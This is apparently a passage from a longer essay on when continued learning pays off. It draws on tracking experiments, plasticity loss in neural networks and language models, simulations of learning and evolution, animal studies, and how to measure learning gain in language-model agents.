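*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) argues that continued learning can help even when the world does not change. *Tracking* means continuing to adjust to recent experience instead of settling on one solution. The paper's main example is a tiny prediction task called the Black and White problem. Koop (2008) describes this task in more detail in *Investigating Experience*, under the name Half-Moon World.

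The world has twenty squares, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones in a row. At each step the agent either wanders to a neighbouring square at random or looks at the colour of the square it is on. It has to predict the probability that a look will show black. The rules never change, but the agent can store only one adjustable number, w, which it turns into a prediction y and updates after each look:

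y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

w ← w + α(colour − y)

Colour is 1 for black and 0 for white. The agent's loss on each look is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the colour it then saw.

If the step size α shrinks to zero, w settles at 0 and the agent predicts 0.5 forever, with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per look. No other constant prediction has a lower loss. With α = 4, an agent that starts at w = 0 and sees black moves to w = 2 and predicts black with probability 0.88. A second black square raises this to 0.92. If it then sees white, the prediction drops to 0.23. These swings lower the loss because the agent usually stays on one colour for a while. Koop ran 30 trials of 200,000 looks at each setting and counted only the second half of each trial. The best trackers cut the loss to between 0.10 and 0.45, depending on how often the agent looked.

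Very large step sizes did worse than settling at 0.5. They pushed w so far in one direction that the agent was very confident when it crossed into the other colour and needed several looks to recover.

### Whether learning is standing in for memory

Koop attributes the benefit of tracking to limited memory, and notes that an agent with enough memory for a complete model of the states could solve the task. But the tracker's advantage doesn't require much memory. The tracker's single number mostly records the last colour it saw, so a natural comparison is a fixed rule that stores that colour and predicts it again with a suitable constant confidence.

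If the squares form a ring, one can calculate how well this rule would do. Let s be the probability of wandering at each step. Between two looks, the agent drifts an average distance of

s / √(1 − s²)

squares, and a drift of d squares, for d up to 10, changes the colour with probability d/10. With s = 0.2, the colour therefore changes about 2% of the time, and the best fixed rule predicts the last colour with probability 0.98. The table compares the expected loss of such a rule with the losses that Koop measured.

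| Chance of looking at each step | Constant prediction | Best tracker | Fixed rule with one bit of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The fixed rule does at least as well as the tracker in every case, and it needs only one changing bit. Sutton and colleagues' claim that tracking can beat any converging algorithm is correct for agents whose prediction depends on w alone. But the converged agent is at a disadvantage because its stored number has to stay constant. Like the two engineers' repeat-or-switch robots, the tracker and the one-bit rule behave much the same. Whether learning gets the credit depends on whether one calls the changing number a policy or a memory.

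The builder has to know how often the colour changes before choosing the rule's confidence. Choosing the tracker's step size takes similar knowledge, because the best value was 8 when the agent looked often and 4 otherwise. Koop also let the agent learn its own step size with IDBD. When the agent was equally likely to look or wander, the step size settled between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that worked best when Koop set it by hand. Learning the step size helped mainly when the builder's starting value was poor. In a shorter test, agents with a fixed step size of 32 had almost three times the loss of agents that started at 32 and adjusted it, but there was no significant difference for starting values between 2 and 8.

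In another variation, w decayed towards zero at every step, including steps when the agent did not look. This helped most when the agent looked rarely, because an old sighting is weak evidence of the present colour.

### Tracking in computer Go

The other stationary example is Go on a 5 × 5 board, where two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Koop used RLGO, a program by David Silver that estimates the probability of winning from a weighted sum of small patterns of stones. The converging version learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking version started each game with small random weights. Before every move, it played 10,000 simulated games against itself from the current position and adjusted its weights to them. These are the results of 200 games between the two for each set of patterns:

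| Largest patterns | Number of patterns | Tracker's wins | Tracker's training time per game | Converging version's training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 1 | 75 | 62.5% | 3.5 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 2 × 2 | 1,371 | 80.5% | 5.7 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| 3 × 3 | 178,518 | 86.5% | 9.1 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

A stone in the centre is usually valuable, so the converging version gives the centre a high weight. In one of Koop's examples, Black has to play near the corner to save a group of stones, and playing in the centre loses the game. The tracking version can temporarily give the corner a higher weight because its weights only have to suit the current game.

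The tracker's advantage grew as the patterns became more detailed, whereas one might expect it to shrink if tracking merely made up for a poor representation. Koop found this slightly surprising, and suggests that with single-stone patterns even the tracker may not have been able to tell which moves were best. Even 178,518 patterns are far too few to treat every position separately, since each of the 25 points can be black, white or empty, giving 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) arrangements. A perfect fixed policy does exist in principle, because Black can always win on this board. No tracker could beat a player who moved first and had memorised the winning replies.

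Many people would call what the tracker does planning rather than learning. Its simulated games use only the rules of Go and its own choice of moves, so they provide no new information about the opponent. It discards its weights after each game, so it is no better prepared for its 200th game than for its first. Its advantage comes from computing after it has seen the position, when it can ignore positions that won't arise.

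Silver later combined both kinds of weights in one program. Each version played 200 games against the weakest setting of GnuGo, an open-source program. The version with only permanent weights won 5% of its games, the version with only temporary weights won 18%, and the combined version won 32%. The first and third versions make a good on-off comparison because both had permanent weights but only the third adapted to the game in progress. Adaptation raised the win rate by 27 percentage points, though the adapting version also did much more computing before each move.

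### The big world hypothesis

Half-Moon and Go are small cases of what Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the *big world hypothesis*. According to *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the hypothesis is that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to represent the best fixed solution. Such an agent should use its limited capacity for whatever matters at present and keep changing its approximate solution as its situation changes.

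Researchers often model this by limiting the agent, for example with a small network or a cap on memory. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such limits can be ad hoc and hard to build in, and that they may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. They instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their environment can carry out any computation and consists of infinitely many cells that all change according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

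The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite region of this world, which is infinite. Some cells hold its input, others its output and others its internal state, and the world's rule carries out its output function π and its update function u. Because the region is finite, the agent can't produce every possible pattern of behaviour, and its internal states must eventually repeat.

This is the stronger sense of "embedded", in which the agent is part of the world. But Lewandowski and colleagues' analysis applies when the world can affect the agent's internal state only through the agent's input cells. They prove that such an agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that exchanges signals with an environment it can't fully observe. The model makes the agent's memory finite, but it doesn't let anything in the world rewrite that memory directly.

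### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal that requires an agent to keep adapting, which they call *interactivity*. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. Interactivity is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent that always turns left scores close to zero because its future is simple to describe even without knowing its past. An agent that follows coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is hard to describe from scratch but easy to describe given the agent's past.

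Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors as a substitute. They give the agent a predictor of its own future behaviour and run two copies of that predictor over the same stretch of behaviour, one frozen at the start and the other still learning:

interactivity ≈ sum of (frozen copy's error)² − sum of (learning copy's error)²

The learning gain here is the agent's improvement in prediction accuracy, rather than reward, over a copy of itself frozen at the start of each stretch. The agent also chooses the behaviour it has to predict, and it trains its policy to make this gain as large as possible.

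The experiment had no outside world, so the agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was linear. The policy was either a deep linear network, whose layers only add and scale their inputs, or a deep ReLU network, in which each unit also outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. The linear networks learned to produce a shifting wave that a fixed predictor could follow only briefly but a learning predictor could keep following. They sustained their interactivity, which increased a lot with extra layers and slightly with extra width. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure.

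Part of this difference may come from the training method. Each policy update had to pass through ten steps of the predictor's learning, with up to four network layers at each step, or effectively up to 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in such long calculations could partly explain why the ReLU networks did badly.

### How far the measure assumes its conclusion

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking to maximise interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the predictor is identical to its frozen copy, so subtracting one's error from the other's gives a score of zero, a result they call trivial. If only the policy stops changing, the agent's actions become regular enough for the predictor to learn them eventually, after which further learning gains little.

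For example, suppose the behaviour to predict is 1, 2, 3, and a predictor starts with the number 0 stored. If it is frozen, it predicts 0 each time, and its squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If it learns by storing the latest number, its squared errors add up to 3. Its interactivity is the difference, 11. Another predictor already has the rule "add one to the last number" and makes no errors, frozen or not, so its interactivity is 0, the same as for an agent that can't learn.

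A separate argument about automata in general treats an automaton that has stopped learning as one whose entire internal state is constant. Holding the state constant removes the automaton's short-term memory as well as its learning rule, so some of the loss may come from forgetting.

Only experiments can show whether a given agent can maintain the gap. The score can be negative if the updates make predictions worse, and such an agent would do better to stop learning. The linear networks' success is therefore evidence that they can keep learning. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity could also learn any less demanding behaviour, including behaviour that earns reward, but they did not test this.

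### When learning stays on but stops helping

The collapse of the ReLU networks resembles a problem researchers have found in more ordinary tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on long series of tasks and found that networks trained with standard methods gradually lost their ability to learn. This *loss of plasticity* differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

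In one experiment, a deep network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images. It was then tested on 200 other images before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder. With well-chosen settings, the network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, or worse. The linear network started afresh on every task, so earlier training could not impair its learning. A frozen copy of the deep network would have been a very weak comparison, because it could only guess at the labels of new pairs. Learning still contributed something late in the series, but having many layers no longer helped.

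Another experiment trained a network on picture categories added five at a time and compared it with one retrained from scratch on the same categories. The network that kept learning did better at first but began to fall behind after 40 categories. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower.

The clearest case of learning that lowers a score is a simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. They didn't run a frozen copy, but since the environment stayed the same, a copy saved at the peak should have kept walking about as well. Compared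 with that copy, the learner's gain would be strongly negative.

Many of the networks' units had stopped responding or had become similar to one another. In the ant's network, the weights also kept growing. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, continually scores how much each unit contributes to the next layer, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it gives the least useful unit new random input weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. With this method, the picture network kept its ability to learn for thousands of tasks. The ant on the constant floor, whose network also had a slight penalty on large weights, improved throughout the experiment.

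For the picture pairs, Dohare and colleagues chose each remedy's settings by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks in the test. This is the lifetime tuning that Mesbahi and colleagues criticised.

### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in text-predicting networks with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. Each model read 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) in each of eight languages, one language at a time, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. They compared the model's ability to learn with its ability earlier in training.

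Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese, and larger ones held out for longer. If P is the number of parameters, the decline began after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts that it starts after 1.8 trillion tokens, though this extrapolates to more than three times the size of the largest model tested. Three small models also declined when they read all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language can't be the whole cause.

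The effect was small. Early cycles made Vietnamese easier to learn, by more than 1.5% for the largest model, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues date the decline from when this improvement peaked. A model that has begun to decline may therefore still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after its first cycle. This decline is much milder than the ant's collapse, and it doesn't suggest that these models would have done better if they had stopped learning.

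The cause of the decline is still unclear. Growing weights and inactive units appeared in some models, but neither consistently matched its timing. Dohare and colleagues describe the loss of diversity under standard training as irreversible, but *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore many of the conditions that help a network learn new features early in training. The effective learning rate is roughly how far each update moves the network relative to the size of its weights, so it can fall as the weights grow even if the step size stays the same.

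## What evolution favours in simulated agents and animals

Natural selection also provides a comparison between learners and non-learners, over many generations and without an experimenter. If the competence an animal gains from learning outweighs the disadvantages, animals that learn should leave more offspring, so learning should evolve. People often reason in reverse too, inferring that learning must be good for animals because many of them learn.

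Neither argument is reliable. Selection acts only on variants that happen to arise, and it favours those that leave more offspring, which aren't always the most skilled. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney rejects the common belief that evolution always favours more powerful learners. Learning uses energy, and an unlucky animal may never get the experience it needs. An animal that avoids snakes by instinct doesn't risk being bitten while learning to avoid them. Animals also learn how to get things they like, such as sweet and fatty food, which in some environments don't help them reproduce. The reverse argument is unreliable because a population can keep an ability to learn that selection no longer favours.

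### Exploration in a noisy bandit

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when an agent with a limited lifetime should learn at all. Their two-arm problem resembles the noiseless one, except that the uncertain arm's rewards vary from pull to pull. Arm A always gives a reward of 0. Arm B's average reward, μ, is drawn at the start of each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Each pull of B then gives μ plus noise with standard deviation σₗ. A large σₚ makes lifetimes differ a lot, which Lange and Sprekeler call ecological uncertainty. The agent needs many pulls to estimate μ if σₗ is large.

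The agent pulls B n times and forms an estimate μ̂ from the payments and from what it knew beforehand. It spends its remaining T − n pulls on B if μ̂ is positive, and on A otherwise. Its expected total is

R(n) = −n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

The exploratory pulls cost 1 each on average, which gives the −n. The expectation is the average payment per pull afterwards, and only lifetimes in which the agent settles on B contribute to it, because A pays nothing. The best number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the one that makes R(n) largest. An agent that never tries B scores 0, so exploring is worthwhile only if R(n) is positive for some n. Here is the formula worked out for four cases:

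| σₚ | σₗ | Lifetime T | Best n | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,000 | 22 | 25.5 |

In the first case, B is the better arm in only about 0.04% of lifetimes, so an agent has almost nothing to learn. In the third case, B is better in 16% of lifetimes, and an agent that knew μ from the start would average 8.3. But the payments are so noisy that, over 100 pulls, an agent would lose more reward by finding out which arm is better than it would gain from knowing. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that the behaviours worth hard-coding include those that take too long to learn, as well as those that always work.

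The formula assumes that the agent chooses n in advance. An agent that could abandon B after a few very bad payoffs would do at least as well, so learning might benefit it in some cases where the formula rules that out.

### Networks that learn not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler then trained neural networks on the same problem, for many combinations of σₚ and σₗ. Each network received its previous action, the resulting reward and a clock. Training played the role of evolution by adjusting the weights between lifetimes, and the weights stayed fixed within each lifetime. To count exploratory pulls, Lange and Sprekeler tested the networks on bandits where B's average was always −1, so B was always the worse arm.

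The trained networks closely matched the theory. In some conditions they tried B and used the results, and in others they always chose A, even in lifetimes when B was better. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and it moved as predicted when lifetimes got longer.

Near the boundary, however, training was unreliable. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights in a condition where learning was slightly better in theory. Some explored to varying degrees, while others never tried B. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

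The last row of the table shows how a non-learner can get stuck. Exploring for 22 pulls gains 25.5 on average, but exploring for one or two pulls loses reward, because so few payments say little about μ. A process that improves agents by small steps may therefore never get from no exploration to enough. So if an evolved agent doesn't learn, that isn't proof that learning would not have paid. (Training by gradient descent is not natural selection, but selection of small variations can meet the same obstacle.)

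A second experiment used a 6 × 6 maze with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of eleven. Whenever the agent found a reward, it went back to the start and could collect the reward again. Networks trained for short lifetimes, such as 10 steps, walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained for longer lifetimes, such as 20 steps, searched for the medium reward, and those trained for even longer ones, such as 50 steps, searched for the largest. The networks that explored also kept track of time, and switched to the small reward near the end if they could no longer reach a better one.

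Networks earned less per step when their lifetime in testing differed from their lifetime in training. The length of a test can therefore determine whether a learner looks competent. An agent suited to a life of 50 steps spends much of a ten-step test looking for things it has no time to use. An agent suited to ten steps never starts looking, even in a longer test.

### How a network with fixed weights can learn

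Some of these networks learned which arm was better although none of their weights changed during a lifetime. They stored the information in their *activity*, the changing signals inside the network. A single artificial neuron is enough to show how this works. Let y be the neuron's state, and suppose it feeds its own output back to itself:

τ dy/dt = −y + 10 f(y − 5) + input

Here f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and τ sets how fast the neuron responds. Without input, the state settles at about 0.07 if it starts below 5 and 9.93 if it starts above 5. A strong positive input pushes it to the upper value, where it stays after the input ends, and a strong negative input returns it to the lower value. The 10 and the 5 never change, but the neuron's state depends on which kind of strong input came last. If the input is a reward signal and the output affects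 a motor, the agent's behaviour changes with experience.

Yamauchi and Beer (1994) evolved recurrent networks, in which signals can circulate, to learn short sequences of bits. They also studied a robot that navigated by landmarks, but it relied on separate hand-designed modules and an external reward signal. Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, evolved a single fixed-weight network that combined learned and reactive behaviour without hand-designed modules or an external reward signal. Their robot had to approach or avoid a light, depending on where a rewarding zone was. Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, points out that they needed a complex scoring function tailored to the task.

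Blynel's own simulated robot had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze held the reward. The reward stayed in one place for five trials, and the robot had time to search the whole maze only in the first. In the other four, entering a "poison" zone in the wrong arm ended the trial. A full test had 20 trials, and a robot that always turned the same way would succeed in 10 of them. Six of ten evolutionary runs produced a robot that succeeded in all 20.

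Blynel traced one robot's memory to a single neuron. In 51 further tests, Blynel set that neuron's starting state to values from −2.5 to 2.5 and left the others at zero. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. So an experimenter could give the robot what it would have learned from a successful first trial by changing one number, without changing any weights.

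### Evolving a circuit that learns what to eat

The sea slug *Aplysia* can learn which foods are edible. *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007) turned this into a task for small circuits. A circuit smells one of two foods, opens or closes its mouth, and after a delay receives a positive or negative signal. In one environment only the first food is edible, and in the other only the second. The environment can switch without warning.

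On random sequences of foods and environments, a circuit is right half the time if it always gives the same response to a smell, or if it repeats rewarded mouth actions but ignores smell. Only a circuit that connects smell, action and result can get everything right. Learning therefore doubles the score, yet Phattanasri and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to evolve. After more than 100 evolutionary experiments, they were convinced that it was essential to lengthen the sequences of trials gradually, score the mouth mainly in the middle of each response, and give later trials more weight than earlier ones.

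The last of these measures makes learning look better than it would in an ordinary test. Phattanasri and colleagues did not count the first trial, when even a perfect learner has to guess, or the first trial after a switch, when it gets the answer wrong. Such mistakes do count for an animal that eats the wrong food first. In ten trials with one switch, a perfect learner makes 1.5 mistakes on average, so it gets 85% right if every trial counts and 100% under their scoring.

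With this help, evolution succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with three neurons. The best circuit scored 99.97% on ten-trial sequences. At rest it had two stable patterns of activity, one for each environment. A negative signal after a switch pushed it from one pattern to the other, where the same smell led to the opposite action.

This circuit adapts, but freezing its weights would give a learning gain of zero, as with Ben's repeat-or-switch robot. Resetting its activity before each trial would remove what it had learned, along with any other short-term memory. In-context learning in language models raises the same difficulty.

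### Whether changeable connections help

*Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and Without Adaptive Synapses* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2003) treats fixed-weight recurrent networks as one of two ways to evolve a controller that changes its policy when conditions change, although many people assume that an agent needs changeable connections to adapt.

Phattanasri and colleagues evolved both kinds of circuit for the food task. With six neurons, 8 of 12 runs succeeded with fixed weights, but only 2 of 15 did with connections that strengthened or weakened according to the neurons' activity. With four or five neurons and changeable connections, every run failed. The best circuit with changeable connections scored 95.4%. These circuits could have evolved rates of change of zero and used the fixed-weight solution, but none did. One likely reason they succeeded less often is that they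 had more numbers to evolve, 90 in a six-neuron circuit compared with 60 for fixed weights.

In the successful circuits, the changeable connections varied about as fast as the neurons' activity, so they worked like extra neurons rather than as a slow store of knowledge. When Phattanasri and colleagues forced the connections to change slowly, no circuit fully succeeded. The best could adjust to one switch of environment but not to the switch back.

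In *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots*, the final weights carried no information about which of two behaviours a robot had learned, since the difference lay in its activity. Freezing the weights still made the robots perform worse. A drop in score after freezing therefore shows that changing weights helped the agent, but not that the weights stored what it had learned.

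Changeable weights can still be useful. Blynel and a colleague had earlier found that fixed-weight networks were easier to evolve for tasks that resemble learning, but that networks with changeable weights coped better when the environment changed in ways that had not occurred during evolution.

### The Baldwin effect

Learning can also affect which behaviours become instinctive in later generations. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and two other writers independently proposed that learning a useful behaviour helps a population survive long enough for evolution to make that behaviour instinctive. What an animal learns does not pass into its genes, but its offspring inherit the ability to learn, and selection then favours any that are born needing to learn less. Turney stresses that in this *Baldwin effect*, learning first helps a population reach a new behaviour, and the drawbacks of learning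 then favour replacing it with instinct.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) made the classic simulation. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, uses a version in which each individual inherits 20 places, each containing 0, 1 or a question mark. Only one string of twenty 0s and 1s is correct, and an individual with any wrong 0 or 1 gets the minimum fitness of 1. Otherwise it makes up to 1,000 guesses at its question marks, and the sooner it finds the correct string, the higher its fitness. If all its other places are correct and it guesses by tossing coins, its results are as follows:

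| Question marks | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No guessing needed | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |

Without question marks, an individual with 19 correct places is no fitter than one with none, so selection has no effect until an individual is born with the perfect string, which happens to about one random individual in a million. With learning, fitness rises gradually with the number of correct places, because each additional one makes guessing quicker.

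The fitness gains shrink as fewer question marks remain, though. Replacing the last five with correct values raises fitness by only 3%, so selection against them is weak. Question marks persisted in simulations of this kind, and Inman Harvey showed in 1993 that this was due to chance rather than selection.

### The hiding effect

Mayley (1997) described a more general version of this problem, the *hiding effect*, in which learning makes individuals with different genes perform so similarly that selection barely favours one over another. *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (Red'ko, 2014) reproduced this effect in a population of 100 organisms, each inheriting a string of 100 zeros and ones. In each of two rounds of learning, an organism tries a random value in every place and keeps it if it is correct, so each inherited error has a one-in-four chance of remaining after both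 rounds. Fitness falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each remaining error. A small constant (one in a million) represents random influences.

Suppose one organism inherits two errors and another inherits six. Without learning, the one with two errors is about 55 (e⁴) times as fit. After two rounds of learning, it is on average only twice as fit. Learning helps both organisms but removes most of the selection for better genes.

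Evolution in Red'ko's simulation could not get started without learning, because random strings have about 50 errors and the fitness differences between them are tiny compared with the random constant. Learning brought organisms close enough to the target for selection to favour the better ones, but progress then stopped at an average of 6.2 inherited errors. When Red'ko halved the chance of trying a new value at each place, evolution took longer but the average fell to 1.4. When learning was switched off after 1,000 generations, evolution went on to produce the perfect string.

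This affects the choice of comparison agent. Just before the switch, a copy frozen at birth would have had about six errors, and learning would have removed most of them, so the gain from learning would look large. But a little later, once selection acted on the inherited strings alone, the population could do without learning altogether, so part of that gain existed only because learning had kept the inherited behaviour from improving.

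Penalizing learning also removed the hiding effect. Red'ko reduced an organism's fitness by a factor of e for every place in its string that it changed by learning. Correcting an error then lowered fitness as much as leaving it, so inherited differences affected fitness again, and evolution reached the perfect string within 200 generations.

### Why simulations disagree

Researchers still disagree about whether learning helps evolution. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, cites 13 studies in which it sped evolution up and nine in which it gave no advantage. Some of the disagreement comes from how the simulations choose parents. Red'ko usually chose them by a lottery weighted by fitness, and evolution then succeeded only with learning. When the better half of the population always survived instead, evolution found the perfect string without learning in roughly 100 generations.

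Pagliuca also objects that most studies ignore how much computation is used and that they use trivial problems. The first objection is serious for Hinton and Nowlan's task. In Le's version, 1,000 individuals can make up to 1,000 guesses each, or a million per generation, and there are only 1,048,576 possible strings. A fair comparison would let evolution without learning try as many strings.

Pagliuca gave the competing methods equal budgets on two harder problems, designing a logic circuit and balancing two poles on a moving cart. Combining evolution with learning produced better solutions than evolution alone, particularly when the learning was noisy. However, offspring in these experiments directly inherited the improvements their parents had learned. That is useful for designing a controller, but the results don't show how selection would act on animals, whose offspring have to learn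 for themselves.

Researchers also disagree because they count different things as evidence. Many counted the question marks left in a population at the end of a simulation, and took a high number to mean that selection had favoured learning. Le's November 2026 study measured selection directly, by checking in each generation whether individuals with more question marks were fitter.

### Selection for learning, measured directly

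Le's individuals could learn socially. Their guesses leaned towards the choices of successful members of the previous generation. In some simulations the target string stayed the same, while in others one of its places flipped with probability ψ in each generation. Let F(q) be the average fitness of a correct individual with q question marks when nothing flips, and C(q) the fitness it loses by having one more, F(q) − F(q + 1). With 20 places, Le's formula for the total effect of one more question mark is

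(ψ/20) × [F(q + 1) − 1] − [1 − ψ(20 − q)/20] × C(q)

The first term is the benefit of being able to adjust if that place flips, which is zero if the target never changes. The second term is the disadvantage of slower learning, which social information can only reduce. For an individual with five question marks that guesses by coin toss, another question mark helps only if the target changes in at least 45% of generations. If social information makes each guess 90% accurate, that threshold falls to 0.4%.

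As the formula predicted for a constant target, selection acted against question marks in all 132 simulation runs, at every strength of social learning. When 80% of places began as question marks, 14% ended that way without social learning and 80% did with one strong form of it. Social learning had only weakened the selection against question marks, and the rest of the effect was due to chance, but the older standard would have counted this result as social learning strongly favouring the ability to learn. After 3,000 generations of a similar simulation, 27.5% of places were question marks in practically every agent, and the others were question marks in practically none. If selection had been maintaining a mixture, some places should have remained question marks in only part of the population.

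With strong social learning, selection began to favour question marks once the target changed about every 16 generations. Without social learning, three-quarters of populations permanently lost the target even when it changed only once in 200 generations. Le concludes that environmental change gives agents a reason to learn and that social learning makes learning practical. The losses were partly due to the design, because the places never mutated, so a population could not regain a value it had lost. The needle-in-a-haystack task is also extreme in giving no credit for partial solutions, and Le's conclusion may not hold for tasks that do.

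Le also explained why Best (1999) had reported that social learning alone could lead a population to the target, while Le had reported in 2019 that it couldn't. None of 12 populations found the target when learners copied only their fitter parent, but ten of 12 did when learners combined the choices of five individuals from the fittest tenth. Copying several individuals produced new combinations of choices, whereas copying one parent only passed on an existing one.

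### Change and predictability in animal environments

A changing environment favours learning only if experience remains reliable for long enough. Suppose an insect must choose between two kinds of fruit on which to lay its eggs, and an inherited preference for one of them is right in 70% of generations. If conditions rarely change during the insect's life, relying on an early experience is right 90% of the time, so evolution favours learning unless its disadvantages outweigh the extra accuracy. If conditions change so fast that early experience is right only 60% of the time, the inherited preference is better, even though the environment is more variable.

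In 1991, David Stephens proposed a theory of animal learning centred on the distinction between kinds of change, and Dunlap and Stephens (2009) tested such ideas by letting fruit flies evolve under different conditions. Lange and Sprekeler conclude from this line of research that both environmental change and predictability affect whether selection favours adaptive behaviour. Such experiments are valuable because the experimenter controls the conditions. If animals from variable habitats are simply observed to learn well, the cause may instead be a difference in food, predators or population size.

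Differences between individuals are even harder to interpret. An animal that learns fast may find more food because it learns fast, or because it is healthier and does everything well. In Le's simulation, when individuals differed in how much they relied on social information, those who relied on it more tended to be fitter, with a correlation of 0.49. But when Le made everybody rely on it completely, average fitness was 16.8, compared with 19.8 when nobody used it. Copying helps while others are still finding things out for themselves. A similar correlation between learning and fitness among wild animals would therefore not show that a population of better learners would do better.

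In *Tracking a fluctuating environment*, Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues (1988) tested pigeons individually in a box with a feeding site at each end. One site gave food with a constant, intermediate probability, while the other changed at random between a high and a low probability, so a bird had to keep checking the changing site to know whether it was currently the better one. The pigeons followed the changes and got nearly as much food as the best possible strategy would have given them, but they did not sample the changing site quite as the model of optimal behaviour predicted. A simpler rule of choice explained many details of their behaviour.

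The benefit of this tracking depends on how many rewards a bird would have got by staying at the constant site. Suppose the constant site gives a reward on half of visits, while the other site always gives one when it is good, never gives one when it is bad, and switches about once every 20 visits. A bird that never leaves the constant site gets 0.50 rewards per visit. A bird that stays at the changing site until a visit fails, then checks it again after every five visits to the constant site, gets about 0.67. The second bird only needs to remember its last result and count to five, so a fixed inherited rule with a short memory could produce this gain too.

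## Tests of learning in language-model agents

An experimenter can easily erase a language-model agent's memory of what it has done, unlike a pigeon's memory of its last visit to a feeding site. Such an agent is a text-predicting model with a harness that stores its notes. If the experimenter deletes the notes and starts a new session, the same model attempts the next task without its earlier experience. This should make learning gain simpler to measure, but the experimenter has to clear the right places, because experience can build up in several.

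### Where experience can build up

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, describes an agent's learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness stores outside the weights, and e for the latest experience. The learning rule U can change θ, s or both.

| What changes | How experience gets in | How to remove it |
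| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Further training during the test | Restore the original weights before each task |
| Context (the text the model currently receives) | Earlier tasks stay in the same session | Start a new session for each task |
| Stored memory | The agent writes notes, and the harness retrieves some of them later | Empty the store, and delete files left in the workspace |
| Skills (written procedures, often with scripts) | The agent adds or edits procedures | Put back the original set |

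In *in-context learning*, material in the input changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, so freezing the weights doesn't remove this kind of learning. An agent that learns only in context therefore shows no gain over a copy with frozen weights, as was the case for the evolved circuits that learned what to eat. The experimenter has to clear the context instead, but only between tasks, so that the agent keeps its short-term memory during each task.

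Weights can change during a test too. In *test-time training*, a program builds a learning objective from the test inputs and uses it to adjust the weights or an adaptive memory. Koop's Go program did something similar by retraining itself before every move.

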